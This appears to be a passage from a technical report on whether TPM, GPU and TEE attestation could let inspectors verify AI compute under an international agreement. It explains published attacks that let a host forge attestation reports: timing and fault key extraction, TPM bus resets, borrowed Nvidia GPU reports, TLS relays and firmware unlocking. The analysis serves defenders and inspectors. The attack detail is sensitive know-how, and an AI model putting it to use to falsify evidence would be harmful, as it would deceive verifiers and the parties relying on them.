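Where firmware can fix the flaw, the fix can protect a verifier even from a hostile owner. AMD says a Turin report with SEV firmware version 5 or higher comes from a chip with the Fabricked fix. If a host goes back to older firmware to use Fabricked, AMD's versioned key prevents it from signing as version 5, so a verifier that requires version 5 will reject the report. The minimum is 28 for Genoa and 29 plus a separate flag for Milan, but on Milan a stolen root secret defeats any minimum. The same defence works against RMPocalypse and Mior only if the repaired firmware has a higher version number or its own flag.

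Older archived reports are harder to judge. Suppose an inspecting body had collected version 4 Turin reports throughout the summer of 2025. In April 2026, it would learn that the host could have forged any of them. The version number shows that forgery was possible but not whether it happened, because a false report has the same form as a true one and a valid signature from the same key. Fresh nonces would not help, because the chip would sign a false report live too, and a trusted time-stamp would prove only when the chip had signed the report.

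Version 5 would not rule out a false report in the months that followed either, because Mior also worked on that firmware. Going by the published tests, a host with a Turin server could have produced false reports on fully updated firmware from the chip's release until at least August 2026. For DDRop and Battering RAM, no version number in the archive would distinguish vulnerable machines from safe ones.

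An investigator would have to look for traces outside the report. The host can remove a board or reinstall the original BIOS before anyone arrives, so the evidence would have to date from the time of the launch. For Fabricked and Mior, the most useful evidence would be a record of which BIOS started the server. SEV-SNP doesn't provide one, because AMD designed it to be safe whatever the BIOS did. A TPM can keep such a record if the first code to run measures the BIOS honestly and nobody has taken the TPM's signing key.

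## TPMs: weak keys, timing leaks and firmware faults

An inspector could request a TPM report from each server along with its TEE report, to detect a modified BIOS of the kind used in Fabricked and Mior. The TPM report helps only if the host can't falsify it too, and researchers have found several ways to falsify TPM reports.

### What a TPM records

A TPM keeps the boot hashes in registers that start at zero. Each time a piece of boot software sends it the hash of the next piece, the TPM computes

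new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next component)

No command sets these registers to a chosen value, so a program that has already run can't remove itself from the record. Only a reset of the TPM returns them to zero (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, *faulTPM*, 2023).

The final value doesn't show which programs ran, so the computer also keeps an event log, an ordinary file that lists each component and its hash. The host can edit the log because it is stored outside the TPM, but the verifier can recompute the value from the log's entries and compare it with the signed value. If someone has removed, changed or reordered an entry, the two won't match. An archive has to keep the log and the signature together, since neither is much use alone.

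The TPM signs the register values and the verifier's nonce with an attestation key. To show that this key belongs to a real TPM, the manufacturer gives each TPM a permanent endorsement key. A certificate authority uses the endorsement key to check that the attestation key is inside the TPM before issuing a certificate for the attestation key.

Unlike AMD's Secure Processor, which hashes a virtual machine's memory itself, a TPM never sees the software and accepts whatever hash arrives.

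### Separate, firmware and virtual TPMs

Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, made by companies such as Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton, and have some physical protection against tampering. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on a security processor already in the computer. Intel's runs on the Management Engine, a small processor in the chipset, and AMD's runs on the Secure Processor.

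Cloud providers supply virtual TPMs, which are programs that usually run under the hypervisor's control. A host that controls the hypervisor can read the TPM's key from memory and sign anything with it, so under an AI agreement the TPM's report would be no better evidence than the host's own statement. If the virtual TPM runs inside a TEE, its key is only as safe as that TEE.

### ROCA: private keys computed from public ones

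In 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues published ROCA, a flaw in the way Infineon's chips generated keys for RSA, an older signature and encryption scheme. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes. RSA is secure because nobody can feasibly work out the primes from their product, provided that the signer chose them at random. Infineon's code used a shortcut that gave every prime the form

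p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a are random.

If M were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large random prime could leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. Infineon used a much larger M, for which the formula excluded nearly all possible remainders. An attacker could try the remaining ones and use a known mathematical method to recover the whole prime from a correct guess.

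*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) summarises the result as the recovery of private keys from public keys alone. For a 2048-bit key, Nemec and colleagues estimated the worst case at just under 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on a thousand. The attacker didn't need access to the machine, because a TPM's certificate contains its public key. An inspector's government could have forged a report as easily as the host could, so a host caught by a genuine report could have claimed that the inspectors had forged it.

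The shortcut also left a pattern in the public key that anyone could test for instantly. An investigator could therefore find every archived report signed with a weak key, but could not tell which were forgeries. Estonia faced a similar problem with its national identity cards, whose chips used the same code.

### TPM-FAIL: keys from signing times

Moghimi and colleagues recovered private keys from TPMs by measuring how long each signature took. Every ECDSA signature depends on a secret number, k, and they needed only partial information about k from each of many signatures. WireTap recovered a private key from a single signature by learning all of k.

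They found that Intel's firmware TPM and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics skipped any zeros at the start of k, so signing took less time when k was small. Intel's code handled k four bits at a time, and one k in 16 begins with four zeros. The attacker keeps the signatures that finished early and rearranges the signing equation:

k = (h + r·d) / s mod n

For the right private key d, each of these signatures gives a small k. A wrong d gives a k that looks random and is small enough only one time in 16. A wrong key therefore has a 1 in 16⁷⁸, or 1 in 2³¹², chance of fitting all 78 fast signatures. There are only about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so almost certainly only the right one fits. Nobody could try every key, but lattice reduction, which searches for unusually small solutions to a set of equations, can find the right one directly.

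Moghimi and colleagues recovered the key from Intel's TPM 92% of the time using 78 fast signatures. To get those 78, they had to collect about 1,248 signatures, which took less than four minutes. Recovering the key from the STMicroelectronics chip took fewer than 40,000 signatures. They also attacked the command that signs the boot record, this time with a different signature scheme, and recovered a key from 1,040 signatures collected in a minute and a half. Over a local network, they extracted a key by timing 45,000 connections to a server that used Intel's TPM to identify itself.

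A host is best placed to carry out this attack because it controls the operating system and can request as many signatures from its own TPM as it likes. It doesn't have to open the server, and the stolen key works anywhere.

Intel told the researchers that its TPM contained an outdated version of Intel's cryptographic library. Intel released a fix in November 2019, nine months after their report. STMicroelectronics took about four months to produce a new version of its chip, which resisted the attack when the researchers tested it.

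### faulTPM: reading AMD's firmware TPM

AMD's firmware TPM keeps its permanent data, including its keys, in encrypted form on the flash chip that holds the BIOS. The encryption key is derived from a secret unique to each processor. Jacob and colleagues adapted the voltage faults that Buhren and Krachenfels had used on AMD servers. They used a fault to run their own program on the Secure Processor and obtain what they needed to compute the encryption key.

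AMD's Zen 3 chips blocked the researchers' method of reading the secret itself. The first step in computing the encryption key always has the same result on a given chip, so the researchers copied that result instead. They could then decrypt the TPM's data without causing further faults on that processor. To get newer data later, an attacker only has to read the flash chip again.

The equipment cost about $195, and an attacker needs two to three hours with the machine. The researchers confirmed the attack on a laptop and two desktop configurations with Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. They used it to defeat disk encryption and did not forge a boot report, but they obtained the TPM's complete internal state, which would let a host sign false reports on any computer.

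### False measurements over the wires

When the TPM is a separate chip, a host can get a false report without extracting the key. The chip exchanges messages with the processor over a few exposed wires. Jacob and colleagues cite work by Winter and Dietrich, who used fairly cheap equipment to listen to these messages and interfered with them to get around the TPM's protections. Moghimi and colleagues mention other attacks that short-circuit pins on the same connection.

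Suppose a host starts a server with a modified BIOS, and the TPM correctly records it. The host then resets the TPM through its wiring while the processor keeps running, which returns the registers to zero. The host takes the approved hashes from the event log of an earlier, honest start and sends them to the TPM in the same order, so the registers now hold the approved values. When an inspector sends a nonce, the TPM signs those values, and the old event log matches them.

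As with false measurements in a TEE, revoking the key wouldn't help. A firmware TPM's main advantage over a separate chip is that it has no exposed wires of this kind. But some resets don't require access to the wires. Jacob and colleagues describe how Han and colleagues reset and forged the registers by exploiting the way computers save power, partly through a gap in the TPM standard.

### The flaws of August 2026

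Researchers at Intel found two new TPM weaknesses that came from the Trusted Computing Group's reference code. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) presented them as AMD's, but Intel (2026) lists its own firmware as vulnerable to the first, including on fifth-generation Xeon servers.

TechSpot also described the problem as an "out-of-bounds read", in which a program reads past the end of its data. The summary of AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* uses that wording, as does the summary of AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation*, a bulletin about a different flaw with a 2025 catalogue number. According to the group's own advisories, both new flaws let a host obtain a certificate for a key that no TPM protects, which is more serious for attestation.

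The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes a flaw in how some TPMs reuse memory. A TPM can load a public key without its private half. If software deletes that key and reuses its place in memory for a hash calculation, a vulnerable TPM keeps the key's name there. The TPM can then confirm to a certificate authority that it holds the key, even though the private half is on the host's own disk. Once the authority issues a certificate, the host can sign false boot records on any computer.

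Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes the second flaw, another timing leak. Before certifying an attestation key, the authority encrypts a secret that only a TPM holding both that key and the right endorsement key should be able to read. A host can decrypt the secret itself by sending the TPM many altered messages and timing its replies, and can then get a false key certified.

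Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) says the attack takes about one decryption for each bit. At a tenth of a second each, a 2048-bit message would take about three and a half minutes. The authority can therefore set a deadline, and by the guidance's calculation, a limit of 100 seconds would leave the attacker with less than half the bits. STMicroelectronics' *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) estimates that the attack takes about two hours on its chips, so the deadline for those chips could be much longer.

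AMD began sending fixes to computer makers in May, and the public learned of the flaws on 11 August. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) then listed AMD and Intel as affected and four other organisations as not affected. The status of the other 31, including Infineon and Nuvoton, was unknown. One of the four unaffected organisations maintains libtpms, a widely used software TPM. It had already fixed the first flaw there under a 2021 catalogue entry, but it stayed in the shared reference code for about five more years.

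A certificate authority can protect itself from the first flaw before the TPM is updated. In one version of the procedure, the TPM's answer contains two names for the key, which are identical only if the key came from outside the TPM. An authority that has kept these answers can use them to find certificates it should not have issued. For the second flaw, the group strongly recommends revoking all attestation keys after the update and certifying new ones.

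A host may also be able to undo an update by reinstalling old firmware. Under the guidance, verifiers should assume that it can unless they know that the TPM prevents it. Since 2025 the TPM standard has allowed for an endorsement key that changes with each firmware version, similar in principle to AMD's versioned key.

### What certification missed

According to Moghimi and colleagues, most separate TPMs have passed tests under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories check a product against a published list of threats. The STMicroelectronics chip in TPM-FAIL was certified at level EAL 4+, and the threat list for TPMs explicitly included timing attacks. Infineon products with the faulty key generation were certified at EAL 5+. Both flaws were in basic functions of the chips, and outside researchers found them without access to the designs.

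STMicroelectronics' 2026 notice lists the same model as affected by the decryption leak, and offers a workaround for this model but no firmware fix. The company's newer ST33K line isn't affected. Its *Inapplicability statement of TCGVRT0010 for STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) says that none of the company's TPMs have the first flaw.

This record is somewhat unfair to certification, since nobody publishes a list of the flaws that laboratories found and manufacturers corrected before sale. Physical attacks on separate TPM chips also seem harder than the faulTPM attack on AMD's firmware TPM. One exception is in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026), which reproduces a notice that someone with physical access could extract one type of encryption key from certain Nuvoton chips, though not a type that signs reports.

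Certificates also have limits that matter for an agreement between states. Germany's cybersecurity agency certified two current Infineon TPM models until February 2031 (BSI, 2026). The certificate names particular firmware versions and includes AVA_VAN.4, a test that covers attackers with "moderate" resources and skill. A state would probably fall under the scheme's higher grade. The certificate covers only the TPM, so it gives no assurance about the BIOS that sends hashes to the TPM or the wires that carry them.

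### Whether a TPM report corroborates a TEE report

Two reports from one server are stronger than one if the host has to defeat them separately. That depends on the type of TPM.

| TPM | What it shares with the TEE | A way for the host to falsify its report |
|---|---|---|
| AMD firmware TPM | The Secure Processor | Voltage faults to copy the TPM's keys |
| Intel firmware TPM | The vendor, and cryptographic code used for SGX's older attestation scheme | The 2026 certificate flaws, if the firmware is old |
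| Separate chip | The server's owner and BIOS | Resetting the chip and sending approved hashes |
| Virtual TPM | The hypervisor or the TEE itself | Reading the key from memory |

AMD's firmware TPM adds very little to the evidence from an SEV-SNP report. The voltage fault that exposes the TPM's keys also exposed the root secret behind SEV-SNP reports on Milan, so a host that could forge evidence from one could probably forge it from the other. Intel's firmware TPM runs on a different processor from TDX, and none of the attacks described so far extracts both keys at once, but the inspectors would still rely on Intel for both.

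A separate TPM chip from another manufacturer is the most useful, because someone who steals an Intel or AMD key still can't sign with the TPM's key. It could also expose the modified BIOS in Fabricked or Mior, unless the host has also falsified the boot record. It would be less useful against DDRop or WireTap, because boot hashes don't cover a board on the memory bus.

Inspectors also have to rule out a relay, in which the TPM report comes from a second machine that started with the approved BIOS. They would need to record each TPM's endorsement key on their first visit, and then prevent the host from moving the chip or reaching its wires. If they can't seal the case, a host that has already forged the TEE report could falsify the TPM report with a short piece of wire and a saved event log.

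## Nvidia GPUs: borrowed reports and firmware exploits

Most AI training computation happens on GPUs, so inspectors would want evidence from them as well as from the server's main processor. Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs can sign attestation reports. TEE.fail describes an attack that passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no TEE at all. The attack used a stolen Intel key and a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, but no stolen Nvidia key.

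Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Earlier GPUs such as the A100 don't have it. Nvidia has published only high-level descriptions of how it works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the design from Nvidia's patents, its open-source driver code, and the traffic between a server and an H100.

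### From the fused key to Nvidia's servers

Nvidia burns a unique, permanent device identity key into each GPU's fuses at the factory. Only a small security processor inside the GPU can read the key.

When the GPU starts, it mixes its fused secret with hashes of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. Buhren and Krachenfels had proposed something similar for AMD, which would have required a new key with every update. To handle these key changes, Nvidia's GPUs use the device identity key to sign a certificate for each new attestation key.

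Someone who stole a GPU's device identity key could therefore certify their own attestation keys and sign any report in that GPU's name. TEE.fail did this on Intel hardware with the provisioning certification key.

To check a GPU, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root. The driver on the server supplies three of them, including the root. A compromised driver could supply a fake root, so the verifier replaces the supplied root with its own stored copy of Nvidia's. It also checks the status of the certificates with Nvidia's online revocation service.

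The GPU then signs a report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. The verifier downloads signed lists of the correct values from another Nvidia service and compares the measurements with them. Unlike with a virtual machine, an inspector cannot compute these values independently, because Nvidia keeps the GPU's firmware closed. The inspector has to rely on Nvidia for the certificates, their revocation status and the correct measurements. A government that distrusted Nvidia, or the American authorities that regulate it, would have little to check these against.

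### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

The GPU's measurements don't cover the training program. That program runs in a virtual machine on the server's main processor, which sends data and commands to the GPU. As Gu and colleagues explain, Nvidia's system therefore needs a CPU TEE such as TDX or SEV-SNP.

The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine first agree on a shared secret, from which they derive session keys (44 on an H100). The virtual machine encrypts its data with these keys and puts it in an unprotected area of memory. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it, and works on it unencrypted in its own memory.

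That memory is harder to tap than a server's because it sits in the same package as the GPU and has no sockets for an interposer. Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package, and Gu and colleagues say that trying to open it would probably ruin the chip.

The virtual machine would be easier for a host to attack than the GPU. It holds the session keys and the data before the GPU gets it, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. A host that used DDRop to read the virtual machine's memory could copy the training data or the keys without attacking the GPU.

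If the host could forge the CPU's report, it could also hide an undeclared program running on a declared H100 in confidential mode. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the virtual machine checks the GPU, but not vice versa. The GPU's report would still be true, since its firmware and settings would be as Nvidia intended, and only the CPU's report would be false.

### How TEE.fail borrowed a report

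A host using a GPU without confidential mode needs a GPU report from somewhere else. In their attack on Phala's dstack toolkit, Chuang and colleagues borrowed a report from another computer and paired it with a TDX quote they had forged with a stolen Intel key.

Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) explains that this was possible because Nvidia's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. Normally, honest software in the virtual machine creates that tie by requesting a report from the GPU it is about to use and then setting up an encrypted session with it. The forged TDX quote hid the fact that no such software was running. A fresh nonce doesn't solve the problem, because the host can forward it to the other computer and get an answer from the GPU there.

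The researchers tested two applications, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks (a common tool for writing and running code) and one that provides a chat interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE. A user of the chat application would have believed that the operator could not read the conversation.

Revoking the GPU's certificate would target the wrong component, because the GPU had signed a true report about itself. Including the GPU's report in the TDX quote, as PAL\*M does, would not help either. That ties the two together only while the TDX keys are safe, since someone who can forge the quote can include any GPU report.

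An inspecting body could still make borrowing harder. Each GPU has its own identity certificate, so inspectors with a list of declared GPUs could reject a report from any other, and would notice if reports for a hundred servers all came from one GPU. But the host could also borrow reports from the declared GPUs by keeping them idle in confidential mode, using them to answer the inspectors' nonces, and doing the real work on undeclared GPUs elsewhere.

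### Relays over encrypted connections

Users of confidential cloud services face a similar risk when they connect. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the client and server exchange random values and agree on secret keys. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report. The virtual machine controls part of this report and must use it to tie the report to that particular connection, or an attacker could present a report from another machine.

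*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, which Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet presented in July 2026, analyses seven ways to do this during the handshake. Four put a single value in the report: the client's random number from the handshake, a separate nonce for attestation, a value computed early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these values. The researchers modelled each in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and found that none prevented relays.

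If the report contains only the client's random number, an attacker can pose as the server without stealing anything. The attacker opens a separate connection to a genuine machine and passes the number on. The machine returns a valid report containing the number, and the attacker shows this report to the client. The client then encrypts its data with keys that the attacker knows.

Including the server's public key makes the relay harder, because the attacker must also prove that they hold the matching private key. The relay works again if that key leaks, for example through a bug or because someone supplied it to the virtual machine from outside. According to CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker exploiting the flaw in Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI computing, must first extract the server's temporary key. That is a serious obstacle for a remote attacker, but less so for a host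 that can read keys off the memory bus, as in TEE.fail.

In their fuller account, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue that a report must depend on a secret shared only by the two ends of the connection. They doubt that attestation during the handshake can ever be tied to the keys that encrypt the user's data, and recommend attesting after the handshake. Sardar has a stake in the debate, having co-authored a competing design that does this. But Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys have all published security advisories about the flaw in their own products.

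The response took almost a year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers first report the flaw to a vendor |
| 23 March 2026 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory |
| 22–23 July 2026 | The Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code goes into an archive, and the authors of a draft internet standard withdraw it |
| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast |
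| 4 September 2026 | Privasys moves to attestation after the handshake |

In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable, though Meta had apparently made some progress. In July they had listed Meta's system as using only the client's random number, but in September they listed an updated specification that combines a nonce with the server's public key. An attacker would need to steal the private key to exploit that version.

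Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The flaw they describe scores 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. These scores are a poor guide for inspectors because WireTap and TEE.fail, which both let a host sign any report, have no score.

Better protocols are appearing. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* announces a redesign meant to tie the report to the TLS session as well as the server's key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes including in the report a hash of the server's fresh contribution to the shared secret. The client can compute the same hash from its own connection, so a report made for another connection won't match. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes another protocol and uses a formal verification tool to confirm that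 an attacker could not pass off evidence from a different machine.

These repairs matter most to customers who want their data to reach a genuine TEE. Inspectors need to know which machine they are talking to, and a secure connection doesn't show them that. The host could forward the encrypted connection, without decrypting it, to an approved machine in another city. The connection would still end in the machine that signed the report, as the protocol guarantees, but that machine would not be in the building being inspected.

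Participants in the standards discussions have asked how a client is supposed to learn which chip identifiers are legitimate. Inspectors would have to compile their own list. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) suggest recognising a GPU by small differences in its memory timings, which a substitute GPU would not reproduce, but they offer the method only for cooperative hosts.

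### What outsiders could inspect on the H100

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University also looked for data that the H100 leaves exposed to the host. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but they gave their confidential virtual machine only one GPU because confidential mode on that server did not support several at once. The study therefore does not cover the links between GPUs, even though AI training normally uses many GPUs.

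The researchers first tested the firewall that confidential mode places around the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings. They wrote a program that made about 4.2 million reads of the main register area from the host. With confidential mode off, roughly 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a nonzero value, compared with only 1,042 when it was on. Nvidia has not documented what most of the registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those 1,042 are harmless. They asked Nvidia to explain why each needs to stay readable.

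Next they examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route that carries management commands, the driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves much of the surrounding information readable, including pointers to the next command in the queue. A host could read this information to follow what the driver is doing. It could also change the pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, which the researchers say may partly undermine the integrity of the computation.

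The researchers also found smaller leaks on other routes. A host can estimate the size of a memory transfer from how long it takes. The commands that wipe GPU memory are signed, but the signals that report their completion are unprotected, so a host could tamper with them. The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia. None of the findings involves a stolen key or a forged attestation report.

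CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its GPUs, uses the sixth route. An AI training program sends its data, model weights and instructions this way, which makes it the most important route for an AI agreement. It is also the one that Gu and colleagues could not assess, because two essential parts of CUDA and the firmware inside the GPU are closed-source. The researchers mark both the confidentiality and the integrity of this route as unknown. They describe how Nvidia ought to protect it, but call their description speculation.

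They could not even establish which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report. An Nvidia talk named one processor, but the company's patents name another. Which one does it makes no difference to security if both are trustworthy, but the conflicting accounts show how little an outsider can confirm. Inspectors from a rival state would probably want access to the firmware's source code before they gave much weight to a GPU report.

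### A mining card turned back into an A100

In *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk in Darmstadt in September 2026, Petri Krohn showed how an owner can remove firmware limits that Nvidia had imposed on the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card built around the same chip as the A100. Nvidia had restricted the card's computing speed and given it only 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory. Krohn (2026) reported unlocking the chip's full computing performance (200 trillion operations per second) and 64 gigabytes of memory.

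A manufacturer can permanently disable part of a chip by burning fuses, and some cheaper products contain defective chips. To find out what limited the mining card, Krohn loaded several versions of its firmware onto a sample A100. The results suggested that the firmware caused the restrictions. He then decrypted a test version of Nvidia's code, found a flaw in it, and used the flaw to bypass the restrictions.

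An agreement that relied on firmware to cap a chip's speed or memory would run the same risk. The owner can buy spare cards, experiment on them for years, and keep old firmware with flaws the manufacturer has since fixed. Inspectors who had counted these mining cards as minor hardware would also have underestimated a site's computing power. Fuses that disconnect parts of the chip should give a firmer limit, because software cannot reconnect those parts.

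The exploit did not break Nvidia's attestation. The card belongs to the A100's generation, which has no confidential computing, so Krohn had no attestation key to steal or report to forge.

Krohn exploited a mistake in Nvidia's own code, and a similar flaw would matter on newer GPUs. An H100 with altered firmware should produce different measurements and a different attestation key, which a verifier would detect. But if the H100's signed firmware contained such a flaw, the GPU could measure that firmware correctly before the host used the flaw to take control, and the report would look normal. Nvidia could then release repaired firmware with new measurements, and verifiers could refuse the old version. That remedy would fail if the host had already used the flaw to copy the device identity key from the fuses.

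### Blackwell and the fused keys

As of 5 December 2026, none of the studies described here reports that anyone has extracted a fused device key from an Nvidia GPU, and none demonstrates an attack on the internal protections of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or of later chips.

This is only weak evidence that the keys are safe. Gu and colleagues ran their tests on an H100 and could not see inside its firmware. Asad and Grunseid tested eight Blackwell GPUs, but they measured only speed and assumed the security guarantees held. Researchers published a way to extract the root secret from AMD's Milan processors several months after the processors went on sale, and others did it with software alone about five years after the processors went on sale.

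Blackwell also doesn't appear to fix the weakness that TEE.fail used. Ars Technica reports that Nvidia's confidential computing in general doesn't tie a GPU's report to a virtual machine, and lists Blackwell's B100 and B200 among the GPUs that offer confidential computing. A host with a stolen Intel key could probably borrow a report from a B100 or B200 too.

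## What happens after an attestation key leaks

A vendor can't take back a stolen attestation key, but it can announce that nobody should trust it anymore. Verifiers then have to check for these announcements and act on them. The form of the announcement depends on how much the vendor knows about the theft.

### Ways to withdraw trust

If the vendor knows which chip's key leaked, it can revoke that chip's certificate by adding the serial number to a public list. Verifiers who check the list will reject every report that depends on the certificate, and other chips are unaffected.

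A vendor may have a false report without knowing which chip's key signed it. Under its old group signature scheme, Intel had to put the signature itself on a revocation list. Under its current scheme, Intel can identify the chip from the certificate that normally comes with the report, even if it never obtains the stolen key. AMD's signing key for cloud providers brings back some of the old difficulty because its certificates omit the chip's identifier.

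When a flaw could have exposed keys across a whole product line, the vendor can't know which ones attackers have extracted. So it releases an update that raises the security version, and tells verifiers to reject attestations from older versions. Honest owners' machines also lose trusted status until they are updated. This works only if updated chips sign with new keys that an attacker can't compute from the old ones.

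### How Intel, AMD and Nvidia do it

Intel calls its procedure TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for a system to be secure. On current processors it involves four steps:

1. Intel releases repaired microcode.
2. The updated processor derives a new provisioning certification key, the key that certifies its attestation keys. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.0* ties this key to both the individual processor and its security version.
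3. Intel computes the public half of the new key from a secret it holds for that processor, and issues a certificate.
4. Intel publishes new verification data listing the versions that count as up to date. A verifier using this data sees machines without the fix as out of date.

Intel warns that an immediate change of status could cut off a large share of a service's users, and recommends a grace period. An operator can download the old verification data the day before the new data appears and keep using it until it expires, typically after 30 days, though Intel sometimes extends the expiry date.

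These extensions have become long. Fortanix, a company that sells confidential-computing software, writes that the valid versions of this data used to be at most six weeks apart. After the TCB recovery of March 2024, Intel kept outdated data valid for up to six months after disclosing the flaw, and it set a limit of twelve months for the November 2024 recovery. Until Intel changed the system, a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell the versions apart, so a host could supply the older one. Inspectors would need to fetch the newest data themselves and apply it immediately to avoid adding to the delays that van Schaik and colleagues found after ÆPIC Leak.

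TCB recovery doesn't help against WireTap or TEE.fail, since a host could extract the renewed key just as it extracted the old one. After TEE.fail, Elod asked on Intel's support forum how to restore a machine whose certification key had leaked, and whether an audit and a physical seal would be enough (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). Elod pointed out that a thief could have taken the key months or years before the buyer installed the processor, for example from a second-hand chip. A seal fitted after the theft would not protect the stolen key. The question had no reply by 29 November 2025, though Intel may have a procedure that it shares with customers privately.

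AMD's renewal is simpler for the owner, since the chip derives its own versioned keys. Anyone can send AMD's certificate service the chip's identifier and version numbers to get the matching certificate. AMD publishes its revocation lists through the same service. If a thief has the root secret, AMD would have to revoke the chip altogether, because even if the service stopped issuing certificates for that chip, the host could reuse one it had already downloaded.

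Nvidia's online revocation service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol, a standard in which the server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This answer is more current than a revocation list downloaded weeks ago, but inspectors need a connection to Nvidia to get it, and Nvidia can see which GPUs they are checking.

Refusing old firmware would not help against a stolen device identity key, which Gu and colleagues describe as immutable. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for attested computing on small devices, compares two ways of storing such a secret. Nobody can replace a secret stored in fuses if the designers left no spare ones, but the manufacturer can erase one stored in battery-backed memory and write a new one, possibly remotely. Unless Nvidia has left room for a second key, a GPU whose device key had leaked could never produce trustworthy reports again.

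### Android's leaked keyboxes

The best-documented case of attestation keys leaking in quantity involves Android phones. A phone uses attestation to show an app, such as a bank's, that the phone is running approved software. Google (2019) required makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later to install an attestation key that Google supplied. According to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), at least 100,000 devices shared each key, so that apps could not use the key to track an individual owner. Google had to send the secret keys to manufacturers, who installed them in phones on the production line.

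A keybox is a file containing an attestation key and its certificates. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that many manufacturers encrypted each keybox so that only one phone could use it. Some used unencrypted keyboxes meant for testing, which anyone who found them could copy to another device. Google forbids these on phones for sale, but it can't fully automate the check and relies partly on manufacturers' declarations and audits.

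Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes other ways attestation keys can leak. A manufacturer may publish a firmware update with a keybox inside, along with the keys to decrypt it. Skilled attackers can also extract attestation keys through flaws in a phone's TEE.

People share keyboxes on forums, in chat groups and in add-ons for modified phones. These add-ons intercept an app's request for attestation and sign a false answer with a leaked key. Many of their users have replaced or altered Android and just want their apps to keep working. A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys a poor fit for mass malware campaigns, because attackers would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and phishing is cheaper.

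People also sell keyboxes, often fraudulently, offering keys that Google has already revoked or soon will. Community reports collected by A-SIT Plus suggest that a widely used keybox often lasts between a few days and a couple of weeks. Some sellers advertise "VIP" keyboxes as lasting months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises doubting this claim without independent evidence.

### How Google revokes keys

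Google set up its own public revocation list in 2019 because it found the standard system too inflexible. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains that each entry identifies a certificate by serial number and marks it as revoked or suspended, sometimes with a reason. A verifier has to check every certificate in the chain against the list.

Google says it typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. It may wait longer if it can safely give the affected phones new keys, or if revocation would affect many people. Immediately revoking a shared key could make 100,000 or more phones fail attestation, nearly all of them belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. A vendor has less reason to delay revocation for a data-centre chip that has its own certificate.

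A leak can go undiscovered for much longer. In *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026), Licel claims that it spots misused keyboxes two months early on average. Licel sells this information, and the bulletin gives no data to support the figure. The figure is still consistent with Google's "several days", which begin only when Google learns of the leak.

In 2025, Google made hardware attestation more important to Play Integrity, its service that gives apps a verdict on whether to trust a phone. From May 2025, every verdict on Android 13 or later required hardware-backed evidence, as *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* (Elliott, 2024) had announced. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that this would change only about 0.4% of the main device verdicts, since the service already used such evidence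 on those phones. Google also began changing verdicts automatically in more situations, including when it sees excessive activity or signs of a stolen key. Apps that use the service can therefore benefit before the key appears on the revocation list.

The larger change is Remote Key Provisioning, which removes the need to send secret keys to factories. The phone's secure hardware has its own secret, and Google's server recognises the matching public key. The phone generates its attestation keys, has the server certify them, and replaces them, currently every 14 days. If Google learns that a phone is compromised, it can stop certifying new keys for that phone alone.

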